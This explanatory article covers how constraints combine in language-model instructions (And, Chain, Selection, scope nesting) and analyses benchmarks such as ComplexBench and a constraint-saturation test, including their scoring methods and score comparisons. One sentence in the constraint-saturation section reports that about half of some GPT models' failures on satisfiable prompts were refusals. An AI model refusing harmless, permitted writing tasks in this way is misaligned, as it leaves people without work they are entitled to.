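# How constraints combine in instructions, and whether language models fail on the combination

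## In what ways can constraints combine in one instruction?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. Instruction following is the ability to produce text that meets the prompt's requirements. Researchers measure it separately from knowledge because an accurate response can still be useless to the person who wrote the prompt, for example if it is 300 words long for a form with room for 50, or is a paragraph when other software needs a table. Prompts for real work often contain several such requirements, and how they combine affects which responses are correct. "Write in French and stay under 100 words" imposes two requirements on every response. "Write in French if the customer lives in Quebec, and otherwise stay under 100 words" contains the same two requirements, but no response has to meet both.

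Since 2024, researchers have built tests for structured instructions, and models score lower on them than on plain lists of requirements. It is hard to tell whether the structure causes the drop, because structured prompts also tend to be longer and to differ in other ways. The answer also depends on how the terms are defined.

### Constraints

A constraint is one requirement on a response that a judge can mark as met or not met. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, sort constraints into four families. Lexical constraints concern particular words, and format constraints concern length, layout, or how a text opens and closes. Semantic constraints cover topic, style and sentiment. Utility constraints cover broader properties, such as factual accuracy, the language of the response, and whether it carries out the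 basic task. Most of the vocabulary used here comes from ComplexBench, the benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method) that the paper introduces.

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check without a human or a second model as judge, such as "at most 100 words" but not "in a vivid style". Verifiable constraints are common in software that calls a language model. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of the output constraints were objectively checkable, mostly constraints on required fields, formats, lengths and keywords.

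### And, Chain, Selection and nested structure

Wen and colleagues use the term "composition types" for the ways constraints can be joined. The simplest is And (conjunction), which requires all the constraints to hold in the same response. Their example is a news summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words. The order of the constraints makes no difference, and deleting one doesn't change what the others mean.

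A Chain consists of n tasks, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which the model must complete in that order, each with its own constraints. In the preprint, Wen and colleagues state that the output of each task depends on that of the task before it; in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they write that it "may" depend. The looser wording fits their examples better, because only some of the tasks depend on earlier ones. One prompt requires the year in which the "Mona Lisa" was painted, then the background, then the painting's impact, and a model could write the third part without the first. Another requires a short example of how continuous learning helps a career, followed by an article that refutes the example, so the model needs the example before it can write the article.

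In a Selection, a condition determines which part of the instruction applies. The instruction has m branches, B₁ to Bₘ, each a task with its own expected output, Y₁ to Yₘ. A selection function S takes the condition, cond, and returns a number from 1 to m. The expected output of the whole instruction is then Y_S(cond), the output of the selected branch. For example, an instruction might ask for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The "Mona Lisa" contains no animal, so S returns 2, which makes the second branch the active branch, and the expected output is Y₂, a description in Chinese. A response in English would be wrong, even though the prompt contains the words "in English".

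These types can contain one another. A task in a Chain may hold a Selection, and a branch of a Selection may hold a Chain or a further Selection, to any depth. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about a user's comment: if the comment is positive, identify the products in it; if it is negative, analyse the reasons, and then do one thing if the reason has nothing to do with the product and another if it does. In the notation above, the second branch B₂ splits into B₂₁ and B₂₂, and a second function S₂ chooses between them. Its condition matters only if the first function has already returned 2. (Wen and colleagues also list "Single", a lone constraint with nothing to combine, as a type of its own.)

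Earlier benchmarks mostly did not distinguish these ways of combining constraints. IFEval and FollowBench, both from 2023, treated the constraints in a prompt as a flat list and averaged the results. IFEval had 541 prompts and 25 kinds of verifiable constraint, and FollowBench had 820 prompts and five broader kinds. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of six earlier test sets, two include Chain and none includes Selection or nesting.

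### A running example

One short instruction can contain all of these types:

> Summarise the customer review below in one sentence of at most 20 words. Then use your summary to write a reply to the customer. If the review is positive, begin the reply with "Thank you" and keep it under 40 words. If the review is negative, begin the reply with "We are sorry"; then, if the complaint is about delivery, sign the reply "Delivery Team", and otherwise sign it "Support Team".
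>
> Review: "The lamp came two weeks late and the box was soaked."

A constraint tree makes the structure visible. Its leaves are the constraints, and its inner nodes show how they are joined or which part of the response they govern. In words, the tree for this instruction runs as follows:

- Chain: the summary first, then the reply
  - Task 1, the summary: And
    - C1: one sentence
    - C2: at most 20 words
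  - Task 2, the reply: Selection, on whether the review is positive or negative
    - Positive: And
      - C3: begins with "Thank you"
      - C4: under 40 words
    - Negative: And
      - C5: begins with "We are sorry"
      - Selection, on whether the complaint is about delivery
        - Delivery: C6, signed "Delivery Team"
        - Anything else: C7, signed "Support Team"

The tree has seven leaves, but only four apply to any one review, because a leaf applies only if every condition above it holds. The lamp review is negative, which rules out C3 and C4, and its complaint is about delivery, which rules out C7. That leaves C1, C2, C5 and C6. If the complaint were about a flickering bulb, C1, C2, C5 and C7 would apply, and if the review were full of praise, C1 to C4 would apply. Since four constraints apply in each case, a plain list of four constraints is a natural comparison.

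The branches are mutually exclusive by design, since no reply can begin with both "Thank you" and "We are sorry". If the inner branches had instead required the words "courier" and "refund", a reply containing both words would pass whatever the complaint was, and a grader could not tell whether the model had applied the condition or just covered both cases. A program can check all seven constraints if a person has recorded in advance which branch applies to each review and the program can find where the summary ends and the reply begins.

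### Conditions on the input and conditions on the output

Both conditions in the running example concern the review, which exists before the model starts writing. Whether the painting shows an animal is also settled before then. A condition can also concern the model's own response, as in "If the word 'error' appears in your answer, end with a link to the help page." The formal definition covers both kinds of condition, because S accepts any condition, but they behave differently in a test.

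When the condition depends on the input, the correct branch is fixed in advance, so the same constraints apply to every model. A tester can also swap in a different review and check whether the response changes as it should. But when a model fails, it may have misjudged the input, for example by taking a sarcastic review for praise, or it may have judged the input correctly and then followed the wrong instructions.

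When a condition depends on the output, the text the model writes determines which constraints apply. If a rule requires a link whenever the response uses the word "error", a model can avoid the requirement by never using the word. Two models may therefore face different numbers of constraints from the same prompt. A checker given only the finished text just has to confirm that the word is absent or the link is present. The difficulty for the model is timing, because language models ordinarily write from beginning to end. A rule such as "if your answer mentions a price, open with a warning" requires the model to anticipate, as it writes the opening, whether it will mention a price later.

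Some instructions fall in between. In the prompt about a user's comment, the reason for the complaint is a fact about the input, but the model has to work it out first, and a mistake leads it to the wrong inner branch. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a benchmark of its own to promote, describes constraints that "fire only when conditions set by other constraints are met". Its example is an automatic refund that depends on a customer's balance and fraud score, which are inputs, although the description sounds close to a condition on the output.

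### Two meanings of "nested"

In the running example, one if-then sits inside a branch of another, which is logical nesting. Mao and Chen study scope nesting, which they call hierarchical instructions. In scope nesting, a constraint applies only to a part of the response that lies within a larger part. Their example, a financial report, contains no "if". The whole response must be a document with three main sections, the section headed "Executive Summary" must contain two subsections, and one of these, "Highlights", must be a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year on year).

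In a scope tree, every leaf applies, and the difficulty is putting each property in the right place. In a logical tree with a Selection, the model must discard some leaves before it starts writing, and it will go wrong if it tries to satisfy them all. A scope tree also needs a different kind of check, because a program that searches the whole response for "YoY" will pass a text in which the term appears in the wrong section or the Executive Summary is missing. Mao and Chen's checker therefore works down from the document to the section to the subsection, and tests only the text it finds there. If it cannot find a region, every constraint inside that region fails.

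Depth of logic and depth of scope are independent. The running example has three layers of logic (a Chain that holds a Selection that holds a Selection) but only one layer of scope, since the summary and the reply are side by side in the response. To deepen only the scope, the prompt could require the answer in JSON, a data format made of named fields, with a "reply" field that contains "opening" and "body" fields and a five-word limit on the opening. A prompt can also mix the two, e.g. with an if-then that applies to one field.

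ComplexBench can restrict a check to part of the output, so Mao and Chen slightly overstate their case when they write that no earlier benchmark, ComplexBench included, restricts a check to a nested region. For constraints that a program can check, ComplexBench first has a language model extract the segment of the response that the constraint concerns. If a prompt sets a 200-word limit for an example and asks for an article after it, the word count covers only the example. However, ComplexBench does not arrange such regions in layers or vary their depth. The "nesting depth" that Wen and colleagues report for ComplexBench counts layers of composition types, while Mao and Chen count layers of scope, so the same depth number means different things in the two papers.

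### Two success rates

Researchers commonly turn marks on single constraints into a score in two ways. The all-pass rate is the share of instructions for which the response meets every applicable constraint. The per-constraint rate is the share of single constraints met, pooled over all instructions. Some papers call the first prompt-level accuracy and the second instruction-level accuracy. These names are confusing because "instruction" in the second means one constraint.

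Suppose a tester tries the running example on ten different reviews, with four constraints each time, or 40 in all. Model A misses one constraint in each of four responses, while model B misses all four in a single response. Both meet 36 of the 40 constraints, a per-constraint rate of 90%, but the all-pass rate is 60% for model A and 90% for model B. For a business that sends the replies out unread, the all-pass rate is the one that matters, because a reply with the right opening and the wrong signature is still a bad reply. A researcher who wants to know which constraints cause trouble learns more from the per-constraint rate.

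The word "applicable" matters in both definitions. A scorer who treated the tree as a flat list would fail even a perfect response to the lamp review on C3 and C7, giving it at most five out of seven, or 71%. If the reply ran to 40 words or more, which the negative branch allows, the scorer would fail it on C4 too.

ComplexBench's main score is a per-constraint rate that also counts questions about the structure, such as whether the response took the right branch, and treats a requirement as failed if it depends on one that failed. Mao and Chen use the all-pass rate as their main score, so the main scores of the two benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model. The all-pass rate tends to fall as a prompt grows longer, even if no single constraint becomes harder, because there are more chances to fail, so a low all-pass rate on long, structured prompts is not by itself evidence that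 the structure caused the failures.

### How common structured instructions are

Wen and colleagues checked how often people write such instructions. They drew two random samples of 300 instructions from an online chat service with more than a million daily users, after narrowing the pool to instructions that were in high demand and representative of their kind. One sample came from individuals with everyday requests, the other from companies using the service for business and research. The researchers counted by hand how many instructions contained each composition type. The everyday instructions were relatively simple, and existing benchmarks already covered their types. The professional ones included more complex types, among them Selection and nested structures. Every instruction fitted the scheme, but the people who sorted them had also designed the categories, and a single service may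 not be typical of others.

Mao and Chen counted scopes in prompts from open-source applications. They filtered a public collection of prompts from GitHub by project popularity and prompt length, and kept the 1,232 templates that state at least one explicit constraint on the output. About half of these accept free text. The other 606 declare a format, such as JSON, a list or labelled sections, and 411 of them (67.8%) contain at least one nested scope. Most of the nesting is shallow, with 255 prompts going one level down, 131 going two, and 25 going three or more. Of all 1,232 templates, a third have a nested scope and about 2% have three or more levels. Of the 606 that declare a format, 171 name two or more formats.

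The two counts cannot be added or compared. The chat sample shows that companies write conditional and nested instructions, but it does not measure how deeply the parts of the output nest. The GitHub sample measures that depth, but a prompt with five if-then rules and a plain-text answer would count there as having no structure.

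## How does ComplexBench test combined constraints, and what did it find?

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions for scoring the responses, or between four and five questions per instruction. Its four constraint families divide into 19 narrower kinds, called dimensions, such as a length limit or a required opening: two lexical, eight format, four semantic and five utility. Wen and colleagues tested 15 models in 2024. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the ranking no longer matters much, but the differences between composition types are still worth examining.

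### Building the instructions

Twelve college students wrote the instructions, in Chinese. Each student received a reference instruction, taken from a real application or an earlier benchmark such as IFEval, and a quota, such as at least two format constraints, one semantic constraint and one Chain. In the paper's example, the reference instruction is to write song lyrics about innovation, in double quotation marks. The student changed the topic to tourism in Beijing and added a second task, writing two comments on the song. To save labour, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 list the constraints already in each reference instruction, and paired the instruction with the quota that needed the fewest edits.

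Other annotators checked that each new instruction was clear and hard, and that every constraint in it affected the output. The guidelines asked for instructions that would be "challenging for most LLMs", so low scores are partly by design. Comparisons between composition types also assume that the students made the instructions about equally hard in each type, which the procedure does not guarantee. For the English version, GLM-4 (a model from Zhipu AI, where some of the researchers work) translated the instructions and people corrected the errors.

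In the students' two-branch Selection instructions, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that ignored the condition and always followed the first branch would have been right in 70% of cases. The annotators therefore wrote m − 1 new versions of each instruction with m branches, keeping the branches but changing the condition so that each branch was correct in one version. For example, the "Mona Lisa" prompt calls for Chinese, and its new version, about a painting of a galloping horse, calls for English. A model that always takes the first of two branches is now right half the time. Because versions of the same instruction share nearly all their text, the 350 Selection instructions contain at most 175 distinct sets of branches, and a model that fails one version is probably more likely to fail the others.

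The composition types differ in more than structure (the last three columns are averages per instruction):

| Composition type | Nesting depth | Instructions | Characters | Scoring questions | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 475 | 279 | 4.09 | 4.14 |
| Chain | 1 | 70 | 352 | 4.83 | 4.94 |
| Chain | 2 | 170 | 487 | 6.24 | 6.32 |
| Selection | 1 | 80 | 753 | 2.91 | 2.06 |
| Selection | 2 | 224 | 664 | 4.40 | 3.09 |
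| Selection | 3 or more | 46 | 1,410 | 5.76 | 3.78 |
| Selection with Chain | 2 | 30 | 440 | 4.37 | 3.63 |
| Selection with Chain | 3 or more | 55 | 399 | 6.18 | 5.27 |

Instructions of depth 2 are often simpler than they sound, because an And counts as a layer of depth. A Chain already has depth 2 if one of its tasks carries several constraints, and so does a Selection with several constraints in a branch.

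A single-layer Selection instruction is nearly three times as long as an And instruction but has half as many constraints. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a study of how the number of instructions in a prompt affects performance, cautions that ComplexBench's lower scores on structured types may reflect other factors, such as task complexity. It also says those types contain more instructions. This is true of Chain, but Selection has fewer by the counts above.

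### From a response to a score

The annotators wrote a yes/no question for every constraint and for every Chain or Selection in an instruction. A program can answer some of the questions (17% in a sample of 200 instructions), and a language model has to answer the rest.

When a program can answer the question, a language model extracts the relevant segment of the response, e = M_ext(I, q, o), where I is the instruction, q the question and o the response. A rule written for that question then checks the segment and returns r_q = R_q(e), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model must copy the segment exactly and return it even if it breaks the requirement.

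For the remaining questions, GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, reads the instruction I, the question q and the response o, writes a short analysis, and gives a yes-or-no answer, r_q = M_eva(I, q, o). Its prompt requires a no if the response is only "basically correct" or lacks what the question is about.

The next step is dependency aggregation. If Dep(q) is the set of questions that q depends on, the final mark is

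r′_q = r_q ∧ ⋀ r_p, for all p in Dep(q),

where ∧ means "and", so r′_q is 1 only if r_q and every r_p are 1. In a Selection, all the questions about the active branch depend on whether the response took that branch. In a Chain, the questions about a later task depend on the earlier one. An And creates no dependencies, so the rule can lower scores on the structured types but not on plain lists.

The overall score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), a measure that Wen and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, InfoBench. If instruction i has m_i questions and r′_ij is the final mark on the j-th of them, then

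DRFR = Σ r′_ij / Σ m_i,

or the number of questions passed divided by the number asked. An instruction with six questions therefore counts twice as much as one with three.

### Two responses scored by hand

The paper's song instruction has six questions, and the last three depend on the first. Suppose response A has lyrics about Beijing without the quotation marks, followed by two glowing comments, one of 20 words and one of 45. Response B has no lyrics, only two glowing comments of 20 words each.

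| Question | Depends on | A, before → after | B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the response contain song lyrics? | none | yes → yes | no → no |
| 2. Are the lyrics about Beijing tourism? | none | yes → yes | no → no |
| 3. Are all the lyrics in double quotation marks? | none | no → no | no → no |
| 4. Do two comments follow the lyrics? | 1 | yes → yes | no → no |
| 5. Do the comments strongly convey appreciation? | 1 | yes → yes | yes → no |
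| 6. Is each comment around 20 words long? | 1 | no → no | yes → no |
| Questions passed | | 4 → 4 | 2 → 0 |

Dependency aggregation leaves response A at 4 out of 6 and lowers response B from 2 to 0. If the benchmark consisted of only these two responses, the DRFR would be 4/12, or 0.333.

The paper's main text describes a stricter rule, in which the questions about a later task depend on all the questions about the earlier one. Under that rule, the missing quotation marks in response A would also cancel questions 4 and 5, leaving a score of 2 out of 6. In the worked example and the Chinese guidelines for annotators, the later questions depend only on whether the model did the earlier task at all. The published scores presumably follow this milder rule, since the annotators recorded the dependencies. The milder rule is also more sensible, because quotation marks around the lyrics have no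 bearing on the comments.

Choosing the wrong branch in a Selection lowers a model's score at least as much as skipping a task in a Chain. If a model mistakes the complaint about the late lamp for praise, it fails the question about the branch and every question about the correct branch, even those its reply happens to satisfy.

### Agreement with human judges

Wen and colleagues compared automatic and human marks for five models' responses to 200 instructions. The marks agreed on 87.82% of individual questions. Agreement was 86.28% on open-ended questions and 95.36% on the questions that programs answer. When GPT-4 answered the latter without programs, agreement fell to 82.02%, which fits the researchers' observation that language models are poor at counting.

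People also compared 500 pairs of responses and chose the better one or called a tie. The ComplexBench scores led to the same choice for 61.4% of the pairs, against 57.4% without dependency aggregation and 51.2% when GPT-4 simply gave each response a mark from 1 to 10. Dependency aggregation improved agreement by 20 pairs out of 500, which is fairly weak evidence that it brings the scores closer to human preference. Agreement of 61% is also not high for a choice among three options, though people may not agree with one another much more often. Wen and colleagues don't report how often they did.

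### Scores by composition type

All 15 models scored highest on And. The table gives the DRFR of GPT-4-1106, which scored best overall, and three weaker models: Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, and ChatGLM3-6B-Chat, a small model that came last.

| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Selection with Chain | Selection with Chain, depth 3 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
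| GPT-4-1106 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.675 | 0.626 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.858 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.757 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 0.845 | 0.644 | 0.561 | 0.505 | 0.482 | 0.682 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Chat | 0.701 | 0.506 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.312 | 0.546 |

GPT-3.5 was less than four points behind GPT-4 on And instructions, which are plain lists of constraints, but 12 points behind on Chain and 20 behind on Selection. The two models would have looked nearly equal on a benchmark made only of And instructions, which is probably the best argument for testing the other types separately. GPT-4's scores need some caution because it was also the judge, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can favour their own output.

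GPT-4's score of 0.800 is the share of questions it passed, so Wen and colleagues understate its failures when they write that it "still fails to complete 20% of complex instructions". The share of instructions on which it passed every question must be below 80%. With an average of 4.61 questions per instruction, it would be about 36% if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster, since one wrong branch can cause several questions to fail, so the true share should be between 36% and 80%.

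Models consistently score lower on the other types than on And, but the effect of depth varies more between models. GPT-4's score on Selection falls from 0.815 at depth 1 to 0.772 at depth 2 and 0.694 beyond that, while the score of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, rises from 0.519 to 0.564 to 0.570. ChatGLM3-6B scored 0.573 on Selection with Chain at depth 2, well above its 0.455 on single-layer Selection. Only 30 instructions combine Selection and Chain at depth 2, so chance may explain much of that difference.

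Since depth 2 mixes several kinds of structure, Wen and colleagues also sorted GPT-3.5's results by how many of each type an instruction contains. Instructions with only one Selection scored 0.682, and adding an And made little difference (0.651). The score was 0.377 with two Selections, 0.308 with two Selections and a Chain, and 0.083 with two Selections, a Chain and an And. Wen and colleagues conclude that nested conditions are much harder than other kinds of nesting. It is plausible that they are harder, but the scores are unreliable. Two Selections with an And scored 0.515, higher than two Selections alone, and one right answer out of twelve would give 0.083. Wen and colleagues do not state how many instructions each score covers.

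The questions about structure can also be scored separately. GPT-4 passed 82.2% of the questions about Selection, which check whether a model chose the right branch, and 72.5% of those about Chain. The averages for the 15 models were 70.9% and 60.6%, respectively. Wen and colleagues suspect that models also struggle to carry out the right branch without interference from the others. GPT-4 did worse on length constraints than on choosing a branch. It met only 43.8% of them, and the best model on length, Baidu's ERNIEBot-4, met 53.2%. A composition type's score therefore also depends on which constraints its instructions contain.

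### Changing only the condition

ComplexBench uses the families of Selection instructions for a second, "coherent" test, in which a model gets credit for a family only if it passes every question on every version. A model that always describes paintings in Chinese passes the version about the "Mona Lisa" but fails the one about the horse, so it gets no credit for that family. Wen and colleagues also computed the ordinary all-pass rate, which scores each version separately. For Selections with several layers, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the families in the coherent test, and the smaller models passed none.

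These figures are low partly because a model has to pass every version. If it passes each version independently with probability q, it passes all n with probability qⁿ. An if-then inside another if-then has at least three branches, and GPT-4 would reach 14.9% on families of three if it passed each version 53% of the time. A coherent score well below qⁿ would suggest that the model favours one branch, while a score close to q would suggest that it either handles a given structure or doesn't.

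Wen and colleagues observe that on single-layer Selections, stronger models lose less in the coherent test, and they infer that these models understand the structure better. The same arithmetic also weakens this inference. With two independent versions, the loss is q − q², which is 25 points when q is 50% and 9 points when q is 90%. Stronger models would therefore lose less even if they understood the structure no better.

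Judge errors also affect the coherent test more than the DRFR. A family of three versions with four or five questions each has about 13 questions. If the judge wrongly failed one correct answer in twenty, a perfect model would pass such a family only about half the time. The test is a good idea because it catches models that guess, but its absolute scores are hard to interpret.

### Splitting an instruction into turns

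To test whether structure was the problem, Wen and colleagues removed it by having people split the instructions into a series of shorter requests, which GPT-3.5 received one at a time. A Chain became its separate tasks, and a Selection became one request to choose the branch and another to carry it out. Instructions of the And type stayed whole, and the scoring questions and their dependencies stayed the same.

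GPT-3.5's overall score fell from 0.682 to 0.652. It lost about three points on single-layer Chain and Selection, and between six and seven points on instructions with three or more layers that contain a Selection. The researchers guess that errors accumulate over the turns, since a mistake in an early answer stays in the conversation. That would fit the larger loss on deeper instructions, which split into more turns. But the experiment tested only one old model, and it changed two things at once by simplifying each request and turning one prompt into a conversation.

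Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, got a different result with a human-made decomposition that the model handled in a single step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, rose from 74.5% to 76.3% overall, and from 65.6% to 71.8% on Selection at depth 2. They attribute the gain to the removal of redundant parts of the instruction, which in a Selection would be the branches that do not apply. The overall gain of 1.8 points may be noise, since the score on And fell by 1.6 points even though a plain list has no structure to decompose. The 6.2-point gain on Selection is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that irrelevant branches do lower a model's performance, at least when the conversation adds no errors of its own.

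### Comparison with IFEval

IFEval tests only flat lists, so a model that does well there and badly on ComplexBench might be weak specifically at handling structure. Wen and colleagues give Llama-3-70B as an example. It beat GPT-4 on IFEval, 78.9 to 75.4, but lost on ComplexBench, 0.757 to 0.800. The breakdown by type supports their reading, because Llama-3-70B trails GPT-4 by about two points on And, compared with about ten on Selection with Chain.

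Other reversals fit this explanation less well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.6 on IFEval and Qwen1.5-7B only 38.8, yet Qwen was slightly ahead on ComplexBench (0.658 to 0.638). Composition cannot explain this reversal, because Qwen was also ahead on And (0.802 to 0.778), where the constraints form a plain list. Language might explain it, since ComplexBench is in Chinese, IFEval is in English, and Qwen comes from a Chinese company. Across nine models, ComplexBench scores correlated at 0.814 with IFEval and at 0.895 with MATH, a set of competition math problems. Nine models are too few to conclude much from the difference, but ComplexBench clearly does not measure something separate from general ability.

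### Scores of later models

Later papers use ComplexBench mainly to test new training methods, and their tables include some untrained models for comparison. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, list Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with eight billion parameters, at 78.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 71.6%. Taken at face value, the small model nearly equals the 80.0% of GPT-4-1106, and GPT-4o is worse than its own predecessor. Two small models that appear in both later papers show why such comparisons fail. One is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other is Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers:

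| Model | Qin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.5% | 66.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | | 71.6% |

The same models' scores differ by 8 and 12 points between the papers. Likely causes include the judge, the language version and the settings for generating responses. Qin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge instead of GPT-4, and Ren and colleagues do not name their judge for ComplexBench. Scores can therefore be safely compared only within a column. In the second column, Qwen3-8B scores higher than GPT-4o. It also does so on IFEval (87.8 to 84.8), but GPT-4o scores higher on FollowBench (70.4 to 56.4).

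Neither table includes the leading models of 2026, so their ComplexBench scores remain unknown here. Both papers give some results by type or depth. Ren and colleagues report that before they trained it, Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger version of Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 64.1% on Selection with Chain at depth 2 and 54.7% at depth 3. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.9% on And, 71.0% on Chain and 59.7% on Selection with Chain at depth 3.

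The small Qwen model scored 26 points lower on the deepest combinations than on plain lists (And), almost the same gap as the 25.5 points for GPT-4-1106 in 2024. Both models' failure rates were also about three times as high on the deepest combinations as on plain lists. But different judges scored the two models, and a small model is a poor guide to whether stronger ones have narrowed the gap.

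## Is the drop larger than adding more constraints would cause?

Models score lower on ComplexBench's structured instructions than on its plain lists, but plain lists also get harder as constraints are added. To attribute the drop to structure, a researcher needs to know how a model would score on a plain list of the same constraints, which is the stacking baseline. If the model scores below this baseline on the structured instruction, something other than the number of constraints is making the instruction harder.

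### Calculating the baseline

The simplest version assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a model that misses one constraint is no more likely to miss another. If the model meets constraint i with probability p_i, its all-pass rate on k constraints is

P(all k met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

or pᵏ if the probabilities are equal. In the running example, four constraints apply to each customer review. A model that meets each of them 95% of the time should pass 81% of the reviews (0.95⁴), whether the constraints come as a list or as a tree of if-thens. If it passed only 70%, the structure, or something that comes with it, would have cost 11 points.

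The per-constraint rate, by contrast, stays at 95% however long the list is, unless each constraint becomes harder to meet when combined with others. ComplexBench's main score is a per-constraint rate, so extra chances to fail don't lower it, but it would drop if the constraints made one another harder to meet.

### Changing only the number of constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured both effects on plain lists. Its test, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, asks for a short text on a given topic that meets between 1 and 12 constraints at once. A program can check all 36 types of constraint. One type bans a letter, another sets an exact number of sentences, and another requires each sentence to start with the last word of the previous one.

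For each prompt, a generator picks constraint types at random, shuffles their order, and discards impossible combinations, such as a ban on digits with a request for five numbers. Each type is equally strict at every k, so longer lists don't contain harder constraints. Vasileva ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5, on 4,527 prompts each, including some deliberately impossible ones that she analysed separately.

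Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate closely followed the formula

r(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

so each added constraint lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and for nine to twelve it was off by only 0.2 points on average. The all-pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and less than 2% with eleven. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, and even its all-pass rate was below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models this happened at three or fewer.

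A steep drop can therefore occur without Chain or Selection. If a benchmark's structured prompts also contain more constraints than its other prompts, scores on them would drop steeply even if structure made no difference.

Some of the 8% decline probably comes from the test's set-up. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning and answer together. In a follow-up with a different output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 88% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, up from 73%. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy were refusals, which are a different problem from losing track of a constraint. The decline also varied by type of constraint, and was about twice as fast for constraints on overall structure, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, as for constraints on particular words and letters.

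### Why average rates cannot be multiplied

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. She used φ, a correlation for yes/no outcomes, to measure how often pairs of constraints fail together. φ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The mean over 601 pairs was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The pairs with the largest values depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic (a word spelled by the first letters of the sentences) fixes the number of sentences, so a response with the wrong number fails both the acrostic and the sentence count. φ for that pair is 0.50.

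Multiplying the published averages, as one might if failures were nearly independent, gives an all-pass rate that is far too low. With eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate was 40.7%, and 0.407⁸ is about 0.08%. The observed all-pass rate was 5.7%, roughly 70 times higher.

One reason is that the average pools very different models. Suppose model A meets 90% of constraints and model B meets 10%, for an average of 50%. Raising that average to the eighth power gives an all-pass rate of 0.4% on prompts with eight constraints. But model A would pass 43% of those prompts and model B almost none, for an average of about 21.5%. Applying the same correction to Vasileva's figures means raising each model's own rate at k = 8 to the eighth power and then averaging. This gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

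That still leaves a gap to 5.7%, which means failures cluster within individual models. Some of the clustering is an artefact of scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the requested tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. When the program checked only the answer, Gemini tended to pass every constraint. If Gemini always passed either all or none of the constraints at k = 8, its all-pass rate would equal its per-constraint rate of 30.2%, and that alone would add two points to the 15-model average. Refusals also make constraints fail together.

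Differences in difficulty also matter, but only if constraints of similar difficulty appear together. Suppose models satisfy half of the constraint types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If a generator draws two types at random, allowing repeats, the average all-pass rate is 25%, which is what the pooled rate of 50% implies. If easy types appear only with easy types and hard types only with hard types, the average is 41%. Vasileva's generator draws at random but discards many combinations, so some grouping is possible. Grouping is probably more common in instructions written by hand, because people choose constraints to suit the topic.

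Even weak correlations add up over a long list. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints at k = 6, so if constraints were independent, it would meet all six 40% of the time. Its actual all-pass rate was at least 50%, because that rate first fell below half at k = 7. If every pair of constraints had the mean correlation of 0.067, the predicted rate would be about 46% under a beta-binomial distribution, which lets a model's success rate vary from prompt to prompt. Pairs of constraints are nearly independent, but assuming independence isn't accurate enough to predict whether a response meets six constraints at once.

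Vasileva's direct check of independence is flawed. She compared the actual all-pass rate with the product of the constraints' average pass rates, and found that the actual rate was 26 points higher at k = 1 and about one point higher at k = 12. But independence is irrelevant when there is only one constraint, so a correct baseline would show no gap at k = 1. She probably used pass rates averaged over prompts of all lengths, which are too low for short prompts. The shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence about whether failures become more independent as constraints accumulate.

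In a retry experiment, three models had five attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as passed if any attempt met every constraint. Independent attempts would have raised the all-pass rate by 51 to 54 points at the peak, but the observed gain was 22 to 24. This suggests that whether a model fails depends largely on the prompt, so measuring a plain-list baseline on the prompts in question is much safer than calculating one from averages.

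### Constraints spread over a conversation

In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of constraints and the length of a conversation separately. Programs check the responses to 1,245 of the benchmark's tasks. Each of these tasks is a conversation with four to ten user turns, in which the user states one to three constraints. The model under test writes only the final response, which must meet all the constraints.

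The 14 models' average all-pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The per-constraint rate did not fall, staying between 33.4% and 40.1%. Under Vasileva's formula, the per-constraint rate with three constraints would be 15% below its one-constraint value.

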